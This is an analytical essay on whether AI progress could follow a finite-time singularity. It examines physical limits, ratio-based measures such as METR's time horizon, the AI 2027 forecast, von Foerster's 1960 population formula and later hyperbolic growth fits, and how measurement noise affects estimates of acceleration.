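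These arguments cap A only if each unit of A needs at least some fixed amount of matter, energy or computation. The number of AI systems running at a given speed meets this condition, as does their total number of operations per second. It isn't obvious that more abstract measures do, such as the quality of a theory or the value of an invention.

Distance also limits progress on Earth. The parts of a computer can't exchange signals faster than light, so a machine spread over a continent needs several milliseconds to coordinate its far ends. Adding hardware can increase a computer's total power but also make it slower to coordinate. This delay is one reason to expect a minimum generation time.

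### What each limit does to the curve

A limit may apply to a quantity's level, the speed at which it grows or its percentage growth rate, and the later curve looks very different in each case. The Sun's output caps the level of power. If factories can deliver only a fixed number of chips a year, they cap the speed at which the stock of chips grows. If the factories can expand, but only by a certain percentage a year, they cap the stock's growth rate.

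Suppose A starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = ¼A², which would make it infinite after four years. A reaches 40 after 3.9 years, about five weeks before it would become infinite. Its speed is then 400 units a year, and its continuously compounded growth rate is 1,000% a year. The table shows what happens if one of these quantities can't rise any further.

| Time | Level stops at 40 | Speed stays at 400 a year | Growth rate stays at 1,000% a year |
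|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 years | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 years | 40 | 80 | 109 |
| 5 years | 40 | 480 | 2.4 million |
| 10 years | 40 | 2,480 | 1.2 × 10^28 |
| Shape of the curve | flat | straight line | exponential |

All three limits remove the singularity and take effect at the same moment, but six years later the highest result is about 26 orders of magnitude above the lowest. A critic who answers a forecast with "physical limits will stop it" therefore also has to name the limit and say which of these quantities it restricts. If A needed energy in proportion to its size, growth in the exponential column would also reach a limit well before ten years.

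Real ceilings seldom cut a curve off so sharply. Modellers usually multiply the speed by a factor that falls to zero at the ceiling K:

dA/dt = ¼A²(1 − A/K).

When A is far below K, the factor is close to 1 and growth is almost hyperbolic. At a tenth of the ceiling, the speed is only 10% lower than it would be with no ceiling. The growth rate keeps rising until A reaches half the ceiling, and the speed keeps rising until A reaches two-thirds of it. In the more familiar *logistic* curve, which has A in place of A², the growth rate falls from the start, so an approaching ceiling is easier to notice.

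With K = 1,000, the level reaches 100 after 3.98 years and 900 after 4.03 years. Most of the growth happens within about 19 days, around the date at which the equation without a ceiling goes to infinity. With a ceiling this high, that date still marks a real and abrupt change, as with the drop, even though nothing becomes infinite. With K = 10, the level takes about 5.3 years to reach 9, and the date no longer marks an abrupt change because the growth follows a fairly ordinary S-curve.

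A stock that runs out can also act as a ceiling, unless people find a substitute. For example, the supply of high-quality human writing for training AI is finite. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this shortage relatively smoothly by training AI on data it generates in simulations and in the real world. If so, the shortage would limit one ingredient but not A.

### Whether the limits are too remote to matter

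Kendiukhov set physical limits aside because they are extremely distant. This does not justify a literal infinity, because infinity is further away than any limit. Growth would also reach even very remote limits quickly under the law that Kendiukhov defends, because that law has a singularity. Growth on Solomonoff's pattern, for example, would cross the vast gap between the sunlight striking the Earth and the Sun's whole output in just over a minute.

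The reply is mostly right about the next decade, though. The Sun's output rules out infinite progress but almost nothing else, so it puts no useful bound on what AI will do by 2035. The limits that could matter by then are much lower, and people can often raise them.

Electricity and chips are the clearest cases. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports the International Energy Agency's finding that grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment hold back the growth of data centres. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency does not expect companies to build all of them. Utilities can build more lines and manufacturers can build more factories, but this takes years, so these constraints mainly limit how fast total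 computing power can grow and don't set a permanent ceiling.

Investment also faces a near-term limit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown roughly 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Another ten years at that pace would multiply it about 9,500-fold. World output is about $115 trillion a year, so annual investment that starts above $12 billion would exceed today's world output within the decade. Investment in AI hardware is already far above $12 billion. Either this trend must slow or the economy must grow at an unprecedented rate, well before the Sun's energy becomes a limit.

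A slowdown in spending wouldn't stop progress, because efficiency can keep improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. If that continued for ten years, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000. They also consider it credible that *effective compute*, the amount of computing power adjusted for better algorithms, could grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade. Data centres' electricity use is expected only to double, so even allowing for AI's growing share of it, most of that increase would have to come from efficiency. A shortage of power would therefore slow this growth without ending it.

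Efficiency gains in conventional chips may end fairly soon. Computing power per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year. If operations per joule improved at the same rate, chips would achieve the 200-fold improvement that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu found was still possible in 2023 in about 13 years, by 2036. Further progress would then need a different kind of hardware, more energy or better software. Of these, software has the least certain limit, because nobody knows how few operations an intelligent system needs.

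## Checking whether the infinity lies in the measure

Limits on matter and energy don't cap every measure of AI progress. Some measures are ratios, which become infinite when the denominator falls to zero, even if nothing in the world becomes infinite.

### A machine that stops failing

Engineers often rate a machine by its *mean time between failures*, the average amount of work it does before it fails. Ord uses this measure to show how a capability score could go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. The table's unit of work is the task.

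| Failure rate | Reliability | Mean number of tasks between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 10,000 |
| 0 | 100% | infinite |

From the first row to the last, the mean goes from 100 to infinity while reliability rises by one percentage point.

The mean can even follow a perfect hyperbola. Suppose the failure rate starts at 1% and falls by a quarter of a percentage point each year. After t years the mean is 400/(4 − t) tasks, which solves dA/dt = A²/400. The feedback exponent is 2, the blow-up integral is finite, and every derivative grows without limit. A forecaster who predicted that the mean would become infinite in four years would be right, but only because the steadily falling failure rate reaches zero then.

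In practice, the last failures are often the hardest to remove. If the failure rate halves every year instead of reaching zero, the mean interval between failures doubles every year and stays finite at every date. Ord accepts that many systems never quite reach 100% reliability, but sees nothing paradoxical about one that does.

A test can also produce an infinite score by luck. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, and dividing 100 tasks by zero failures gives an infinite mean number of tasks per failure. Even after 1,000 tasks without a failure, we can only conclude with 95% confidence that the mean is above about 330.

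### The edge of a black hole

Physicists call an infinity that comes from their way of measuring a *coordinate singularity*. An *essential singularity* remains whatever coordinates they use.

The standard example goes back to 1916, when Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of what physicists now call a black hole. Schwarzschild labelled each distance from the centre with a coordinate r. Outside the hole, a small step dr in this coordinate corresponds to a real distance of

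dr/√(1 − r_s/r).

Here r_s is the radius of the *event horizon*, the boundary of the region from which nothing can escape. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, r_s is about 3 kilometres. At r = r_s the square root is zero, so the expression is infinite.

Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity was an artefact of Schwarzschild's coordinates. In other coordinates the formulas stay finite at the horizon, and an astronaut would fall through it in a finite time by their own watch. The curvature of space and time doesn't depend on the coordinates. A standard measure of it is proportional to r_s²/r⁶, which is finite at the horizon and infinite only at the centre. No change of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre, and most physicists expect to need a new theory to describe what happens there.

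AI researchers have no equivalent of curvature to settle the matter. Finding a second measure that stays finite doesn't settle it, because one always exists. For any positive A, A/(1 + A) lies between 0 and 1, even if A is a number of factories. A forecaster has to look at what A stands for. If A is a number of computers or joules, it can't become infinite, so the equation must stop holding before then. If A is the number of tasks divided by the number of failures, it becomes infinite when there are no failures.

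### Which changes of scale keep the infinity

Ord calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. When one has a singularity, the other has one at the same date.

Raising A to a positive power gives a similar measure, but changes the feedback exponent. If dA/dt = kA^p and B = A^m, then

dB/dt = mkB^(1 + (p−1)/m).

The earlier example with p = 1.1 had the solution (40/(40 − t))^10. Its tenth root, 40/(40 − t), describes the same progress and reaches infinity on the same date, but has p = 2. The size of p therefore depends partly on the scale, but raising the measure to a positive power does not change whether p is above 1.

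Taking the logarithm also preserves a singularity, but it changes slower growth more drastically. It turns exponential growth into linear growth, and super-exponential growth such as e^(0.05t²) into quadratic growth, 0.05t².

Mapping A onto a bounded score removes the singularity. If A = 4/(4 − t), the score A/(1 + A) equals 4/(8 − t). It starts at 0.5 and reaches 1 after four years, when A becomes infinite. At that point the score is rising by only 0.25 per year.

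*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that a claim such as "AI is improving exponentially" needs a scale on which each point always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. Detecting a singularity requires only a similar measure, but a measure can fail to be even similar. Ord gives the example of effective compute. An unlimited amount would solve many problems, but much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers, and performance might level off on work without them.

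### Linear and exponential progress at chess

Chess ratings show how much a description of progress can depend on the scale. They are based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which each player has a strength and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that 400 extra points mean ten times the strength.

Suppose a chess program gains 50 Elo points a year. Leaving draws aside, it does this well against its original version:

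| Years | Elo points gained | Strength | Chance of beating the original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises in a straight line, the strength grows exponentially at about 33% a year, and the chance of winning levels off.

Thorstad's claim that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains at chess depends on measuring those gains on the Elo scale. If each doubling of computing power adds 50 Elo points, it also multiplies strength by 1.33, so strength grows in proportion to computing power raised to an exponent of about 0.4, rather than to its logarithm. This weakens the chess example as evidence for diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that returns are high. For self-improvement, what matters is how much a better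 system contributes to research, and neither chess scale measures that.

### METR's time horizon

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks averages the times of those who succeed. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, with six runs at each. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours:

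1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

The number β sets the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works. When AI systems complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

In early 2026 the best public models had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%, according to the METR estimates in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 12-hour estimate had a range of 5 to 61 hours, partly because METR had too few hard tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged the test to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

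In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged.

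Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A stretch of fast doublings may reflect an easy part of the scale rather than faster progress.

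### What an infinite horizon would mean

The early-2026 horizons of 12 hours and 1.5 hours imply that β is ⅔. If β stays there while the 50% horizon grows, the formula gives these success rates:

| 50% horizon | Success on one-hour tasks | Success on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 84% | 31% |
| 120 hours | 96% | 68% |
| 1,200 hours | 99.1% | 91% |
| 12,000 hours | 99.8% | 98% |
| infinite | 100% | 100% |

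An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, however long they are. Ord points out that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience. Another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

An infinite 50% horizon could mean even less if the success rate levelled off above 50% as tasks got longer. A system that succeeded at 60% of tasks of every length would never fall to 50%, so its horizon would be infinite even though it failed at 40% of them.

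Ord describes the time horizon as only "somewhat like" a mean time between failures, and the data support this caution. If failures occurred randomly at a constant rate per hour of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. In Metavert's figures, it is between a tenth and a quarter. Many failures also aren't random. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A long run of successes also doesn't lengthen the horizon, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks.

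AI research also involves judgements that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November update, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even if models reached an infinite horizon on checkable tasks, people might therefore still have to choose which research to do.

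Ord also doubts that a rising horizon would make generation times fall rapidly, because the horizon measures duration, not speed. Perfect reliability at engineering would still save researchers much checking, so the date the horizon became infinite could matter in practice.

### The AI 2027 forecast and its critics

The AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports. The group used it in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. One version of the model kept the doubling time of the horizon constant. In another, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, infinitely many of them take

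4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The table starts both versions from a horizon of one hour.

| Months | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 415 hours |
| 36 | 512 hours | 3.8 million hours |
| 39 | 861 hours | 35 billion hours |
| 40 | 1,024 hours | no finite value |

The right-hand column follows a power law with p of about 1.15. At 36 months its horizon is about 1,900 years of full-time work, far longer than any task METR could time a person doing.

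In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, published a long attack on the model, arguing that the group had given little justification for the super-exponential curve, that the curve fitted past horizons poorly, and that the starting horizon had too little influence on the forecast. The arithmetic supports the last point. Starting from one hour, the shrinking doublings reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, after 27 months. Starting from one second, a horizon 3,600 times shorter, they take only nine months longer, and the horizon still becomes infinite at 40 months. If every doubling took the same time, the shorter starting horizon would add almost four years.

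Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the super-exponential option. People can carry on projects of almost any length, so an AI system that matched them at every length would have an infinite horizon. That horizon would represent a human level of ability, which is finite, yet exponential growth could never reach it in finite time. This is a good reason to expect doubling times to shorten eventually, but it doesn't establish when the shortening starts or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last, and the predicted date depends on both.

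Early results fell behind the super-exponential curve. A comment on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, while the curve on an *AI 2027* graph reached four hours by the end of that year. METR estimated a horizon of 1.5 hours for public models in early 2026, although it thought companies' internal models had probably reached three to four hours.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such forecasts with data on work inside AI companies. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work was about 12 minutes at the start of September 2026, while an extrapolation of METR's measure gave 26.7 hours. Naam concludes that the forecasts badly overestimate AI. The gap is large, but part of it may come from the mix of tasks. For example, if more than a fifth of requests at every length were impossible, even the most capable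 system would have no 80% horizon. Naam responds to an objection about impossible tasks in an addendum.

In December 2025 the group released a replacement, the AI Futures Model. Its horizon depends on effective compute instead of directly on the calendar, so a slowdown in computing power or research also slows the horizon's growth. The model also includes less help from AI before coding is fully automated, which is the main reason its forecast for full automation was about three years later than the old model's. That milestone requires a long but finite horizon.

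The new model still allows super-exponential growth, but each doubling of the horizon can now require a smaller increase in effective compute than the last. Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes one doubling of effective compute, the second takes 0.9 of a doubling, the third 0.81, and so on. These amounts add up to ten doublings, so the horizon becomes infinite when effective compute has grown 1,024-fold. Effective compute is still finite at that point and can keep rising.

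## Fitting a blow-up date to historical data

Some forecasters fit a growth curve to centuries of data and extend it to the date at which it becomes infinite. The most famous such curve, for world population, becomes infinite on 13 November 2026.

### The population formula of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a five-page article in the journal *Science*, started from a disagreement with standard ecology. Ecologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food. This works for fruit flies in milk bottles. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may live better and grow faster. They made the growth rate rise with the population N:

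dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

This is the power law with p = 1 + 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/(T − t)^k,

where T is the date of the infinity. The team collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and chose the constants that gave the smallest squared errors. They found that k was 0.990 ± 0.009, K was about 179 billion, and T was 2026.87 ± 5.50 years. The feedback exponent p is therefore about 2.01, almost exactly that of a simple hyperbola. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

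The article claims that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, given the formula and the population figures of their times. The formula also implies a world population of one about 200 billion years ago, though the article notes that no astronomer believes the universe is that old.

### A joke with a purpose

The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) interviewed the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen for Newsweek. Cohen calls the exact day a joke and points to the margin of 5½ years either way in von Foerster's article. With that margin, the article could only place the infinity between 2021 and 2032.

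Von Foerster didn't expect an infinity either. Time's 1960 report *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* said so, and explained that the equation was a way to get attention for population control. The article ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, which at the time meant halving the birth rate. The complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha later discussed the article with von Foerster. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls a tongue-in-cheek argument that people should control their population before the planet's limits did it for them.

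Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never explained the trick in print. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026), a historian's account based on his papers, describes how he, after writing the article in a deadpan style, took a joke letter about it seriously. *Science* sent him the letter, which it planned to publish, and he wrote a withering reply. He learned at the last moment that the letter was a joke and hurried to revise his reply.

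The growth law itself was a serious claim, however, and 66 years of later data can test it.

### How the population left the curve

The table compares the actual population with the 1960 formula's value in the middle of each year. The first four actual figures come from Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), and the last comes from the World Bank.

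| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

For three decades the population was slightly larger than the formula predicted. MacEachern told Newsweek that the formula's accuracy began to decline only around 1993. Even in 1999 its error was about as large as in 1974, though in the other direction.

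The growth rate had diverged from the curve much earlier. According to Johansen and Sornette, it peaked in 1970 at 2.1% a year. Under the formula it should have kept rising, to 2.5% in 1987 and 3.6% in 1999. The growth rate had therefore stopped rising more than 20 years before the population level made this obvious. A forecaster who checks a hyperbola only against the level will learn very late that it has failed.

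The population was about 8.3 billion in October 2026 (DeGeurin, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026). Its growth had stopped accelerating, but not because of famine or lack of room. According to Cohen, von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That choice broke the feedback loop assumed in the equation long before growth reached any physical limit. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s (Kurier, *Weltbevölkerung*, 2026).

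### Four phases instead of one law

The physicist Yakovenko (2025) repeated the analysis in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and plotting 1/N instead of N. If growth is hyperbolic with p = 2, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the blow-up date, so departures are easy to see. The data did not follow a single line.

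| Period | Growth | Where the fitted curve leads |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | exponential, about 2.7-fold every 2,800 years | never infinite |
| 3000 BCE to 1700 | gradually faster than exponential | infinite in 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | hyperbolic | infinite in 2030 |
| Since 2000 | slower than the hyperbola | a peak in 2030 |

The date of 2030 is close to von Foerster's 2026, but it depends on data from after 1700. Around 1693 the speed of population growth roughly quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A fit to the earlier data alone puts the infinity eleven centuries later. On this analysis, Elizabeth I could not have predicted 2026 to within 110 years, because the acceleration had not yet happened.

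For the last phase, Yakovenko replaces the time left, T − t, with √((T − t)² + 32²). Far from T, this changes almost nothing. Near T, the curve no longer goes to infinity but peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030, then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The curve fits three centuries of data well, but this is weak evidence that population will really peak then, because any curve of this form must peak at T. The UN's count is already above 8.23 billion, although Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. Yakovenko accepts that the decline may start a decade or two later. The evidence that hyperbolic growth has ended is much stronger than the evidence for what comes next.

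Yakovenko's explanation for the end resembles the minimum generation time in Ord's model. The time the population took to grow 2.7-fold had fallen from 2,800 years to about a human lifetime, and population growth can't easily go faster than that because it depends on how quickly people live and reproduce.

### The economic versions

The economist Michael Kremer supplied a theory for such growth in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, more people produce more ideas, which improve technology and allow more people to be fed. If food is the only limit on population, the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Kremer tested this on estimates going back to one million BC and found that each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year. If growth continued in that proportion, the population would go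 from 3 billion in 1960 to infinity in about 2024. Kremer made no such forecast, and in his full model people have fewer children once they are rich enough.

Kremer also ran a test that didn't depend on the shape of the world population curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by the time Europeans reached the others. The regions did rank roughly in order of size, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Five regions are a small sample, but the pattern is evidence for the feedback loop itself.

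Johansen and Sornette fitted power laws to UN population data from the year 0 to 1998, to estimates of world output over the same period, and to stock indices, including a Dow Jones series extended back to 1790. Some of the fitted curves included oscillations that speed up as the blow-up date approaches. They concluded that population and the economy were both heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted this singularity as an abrupt change of regime, since a finite Earth can't hold infinitely many people, and thought the change might already have begun when population growth slowed after 1970.

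Their stock-market fit predicted that the Dow Jones index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The index ended 2020 just above 30,000 and ended 2025 below 50,000. The first forecast was a few years early, and the second was much further off, as one would expect from a curve that steepens towards infinity.

David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the equation. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) presents the work to general readers, and a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), gives the full model. The model uses estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, since 10,000 BCE or earlier. Growth depends on both the level of output and the shocks, so the model produces a range of possible futures.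 Output explodes in nearly all of them, with a median date of 2047.

Roodman contrasts this forecast with an ordinary economist's expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, and cautiously concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. That conclusion is easier to defend than the blow-up date. The model uses one rule to relate the growth rate to the level of output over twelve thousand years, so a few decades without acceleration do little to change its forecast.

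In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity instead of fitting a date to one. He defined it as a sharp acceleration of growth, not necessarily to infinity, and asked what economic statistics would look like if computers were about to cause one. For example, productivity growth should be rising, and owners of capital should be receiving a growing share of income. Five of his seven tests were negative. The other two were positive, but the trends were so slow that the acceleration would still be many decades away. The data predate today's AI systems, so the results may be out of date. The method is still better than extrapolation because it examines the steps by which growth would have to accelerate, and those steps should appear in the statistics before output takes off.

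### In defence of the long curves

Hyperbolas describe a great deal of history with very few numbers. Von Foerster's fits nearly two thousand years of data with three constants, and no single exponential fits nearly as well. In Roodman's fit, most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. Hyperbolas also have some theoretical support. Roodman considers acceleration easier to explain than steady exponential growth, which needs a feedback exponent of exactly 1.

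The same theory can account for the end of the acceleration. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that world output accelerated over the last 10,000 years, but income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. For most of history, extra output supported more people, who produced more ideas. Once richer families began to have fewer children, extra output no longer led to more people. AI systems that could replace human workers might restore the link between output and ideas, because extra output could buy more computers. This argument gives the historical curves some relevance to AI, but it depends on whether machines can do the work, which can't be determined from population data.

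### Guesswork in the early data

Long-run curves rely on figures for centuries when nobody counted the world's population. Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that statisticians generated these figures with regression models. Fitting a smooth curve to them therefore partly recovers the curve the statisticians used. Estimates of early world output are mostly population multiplied by a guess at income per person, so the economic fits don't independently confirm the population fits.

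A single law may also be the wrong description. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that the world economy has passed through a series of exponentials, with output doubling about every 250,000 years among hunters, 1,000 years among farmers and 15 years in the industrial age. Such a series looks hyperbolic over a long period, but none of its phases contains a singularity. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that the early data are too poor to favour a smooth hyperbola over a few separate revolutions. Yakovenko's break around 1693 supports Garfinkel on this point, although growth after it was hyperbolic.

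Curves of the same shape can also come from different processes. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) examined two lists of milestones in the history of the universe and of life, from the origin of the Milky Way to the emergence of democracy. In both lists, the rate of milestones follows a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2029 in one and 2027 in the other. Bellina and colleagues show that this pattern differs from population growth, where the number of people is itself hyperbolic. The number of milestones grows as a logarithm, because only their rate is hyperbolic. Earlier writers had taken the agreement with von Foerster's date as a sign of one underlying process. Bellina and colleagues add that the infinity disappears when the same models advance in steps, as it does in Ord's.

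A simpler reason to distrust the milestone dates is that people remember recent events in more detail than remote ones. If the gaps between listed events are proportional to how long ago the events happened, the rate of events follows a hyperbola that blows up at about the time of writing, whatever century that is.

### Why a good fit can't confirm a blow-up

Researchers have fitted power laws to much the same population history and got very different blow-up dates. The exponent in the table is k in von Foerster's formula, the power to which the time left before the blow-up is raised.

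| Fit | Exponent | Infinite in |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 0.99 | 2027 |
| Yakovenko, from 1700 on | 1 | 2030 |
| Johansen and Sornette, three dates chosen in advance | 0.88, 1.01, 1.14 | 2030, 2040, 2050 |
| Johansen and Sornette, best fit with oscillations | 1.4 | 2056 |
| Johansen and Sornette, date left free | 1.9 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, second fit with oscillations | 1.7 | 2079 |

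A later blow-up date can compensate for a larger exponent, so different pairs of date and exponent fit the data almost equally well. Johansen and Sornette found many solutions whose typical errors differed by only a few per cent, too little to justify choosing one over another. Adding oscillations to the equation reduced the errors about fourfold, but it then had seven adjustable constants to fit to a short list of population figures.

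The published margins understate this uncertainty. Von Foerster's ran from 2021 to 2032, and Johansen and Sornette's runs from 2042 to 2062, so they don't overlap. Each margin measures only how far the date could move if the chosen equation were correct. Johansen and Sornette obtained their margin by repeating the fit on eight versions of the data. They set aside the version that stopped in 1970, the only one a forecaster that year would have had, because its result disagreed with the rest.

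Even perfect past data can't show whether growth will blow up, because that depends on growth at every level up to infinity. But a false forecast can often be detected before its date arrives, because fitting the curve again to newer data gives a later date. Suppose growth has settled at a constant 2% a year, and a forecaster keeps fitting a hyperbola with p = 2 to the current level and growth rate. The time left is always 1 divided by the growth rate, which is 50 years. The forecast made in 1970 gives 2020, and the one made in 2020 gives 2070. If growth were really hyperbolic, later forecasts would keep giving the same date.

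### How noise swamps the higher derivatives

Every derivative must grow without limit before a singularity, but measurement error makes it hopeless to look for this in the data beyond the first or second derivative.

To estimate a derivative from yearly figures, one takes differences. The first difference is this year's value minus last year's. The second is the change in the first difference, which equals the latest value, minus twice the one before, plus the one before that. If each value has an independent error with variance σ², the variance of a difference is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. For the second difference this is 1² + 2² + 1² = 6. In general, the variance of the nth difference is

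σ² × (2n)!/(n!)².

The next table applies this to a true hyperbola, A = 1/(T − t), last measured ten years before T. Someone measures ln A once a year with a standard error of 0.01, or about 1% of A, far more precise than any historical series.

| Difference | Weights | Variance, as a multiple of σ² | True value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −1 | 2 | 0.095 | 0.014 |
| Second | 1, −2, 1 | 6 | 0.0083 | 0.024 |
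| Third | 1, −3, 3, −1 | 20 | 0.0013 | 0.045 |
| Fourth | 1, −4, 6, −4, 1 | 70 | 0.0003 | 0.084 |

The growth rate is easy to distinguish from the noise, but each higher-order difference has more noise and less signal. The error is already three times as large as the signal in the second difference, and about 280 times as large in the fourth.

Measuring more often makes a single second difference less reliable. With monthly instead of yearly figures, the true second difference would be about 144 times smaller, but its error would be the same. Fitting a smooth curve to many points works better, but it assumes that growth followed one smooth curve throughout. Errors shared by all the measurements matter less, since a constant error cancels out of every difference.

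### Whether AI progress is accelerating

The Epoch Capabilities Index is among the best series for asking this about AI. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year over the previous two years, almost twice the rate of about 8 points a year over the two years before. In September 2026, it put the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 then reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. Within days, Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that record.

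Progress on this scale sped up around 2024, but it's less clear that it has kept speeding up. A rise from 8 to 15 points a year over two years is an acceleration of 3.5 points a year, per year. Had that continued, the average since September 2024 would have been 17 or 18 points a year, but it was 14. These figures fit a single step from one steady pace to a faster one better than they fit constant acceleration. METR's time horizon gives some support to continued acceleration, since its doubling time has shortened. The November record might be the start of another step, but at 14 points a year, five points is only about four months of progress, and one strong release could produce that without any change in the trend.

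A second derivative estimated from such a series is very uncertain. Suppose each score has an independent error of 2 points, and the best scores in three successive Novembers are 146, 160 and 174. The second difference is zero, but its standard error is 4.9 points, so the true pace could easily have risen from 14 to 17 points a year. The fourth difference of five yearly scores would have an error of about 17 points, more than a year's progress. Fitting a parabola to 20 evenly spaced scores over two years reduces the error in the second derivative to about 2.7 points per year per year. With 40 scores over four years, the error is about 0.5, small enough to detect an acceleration as large as the one around 2024.

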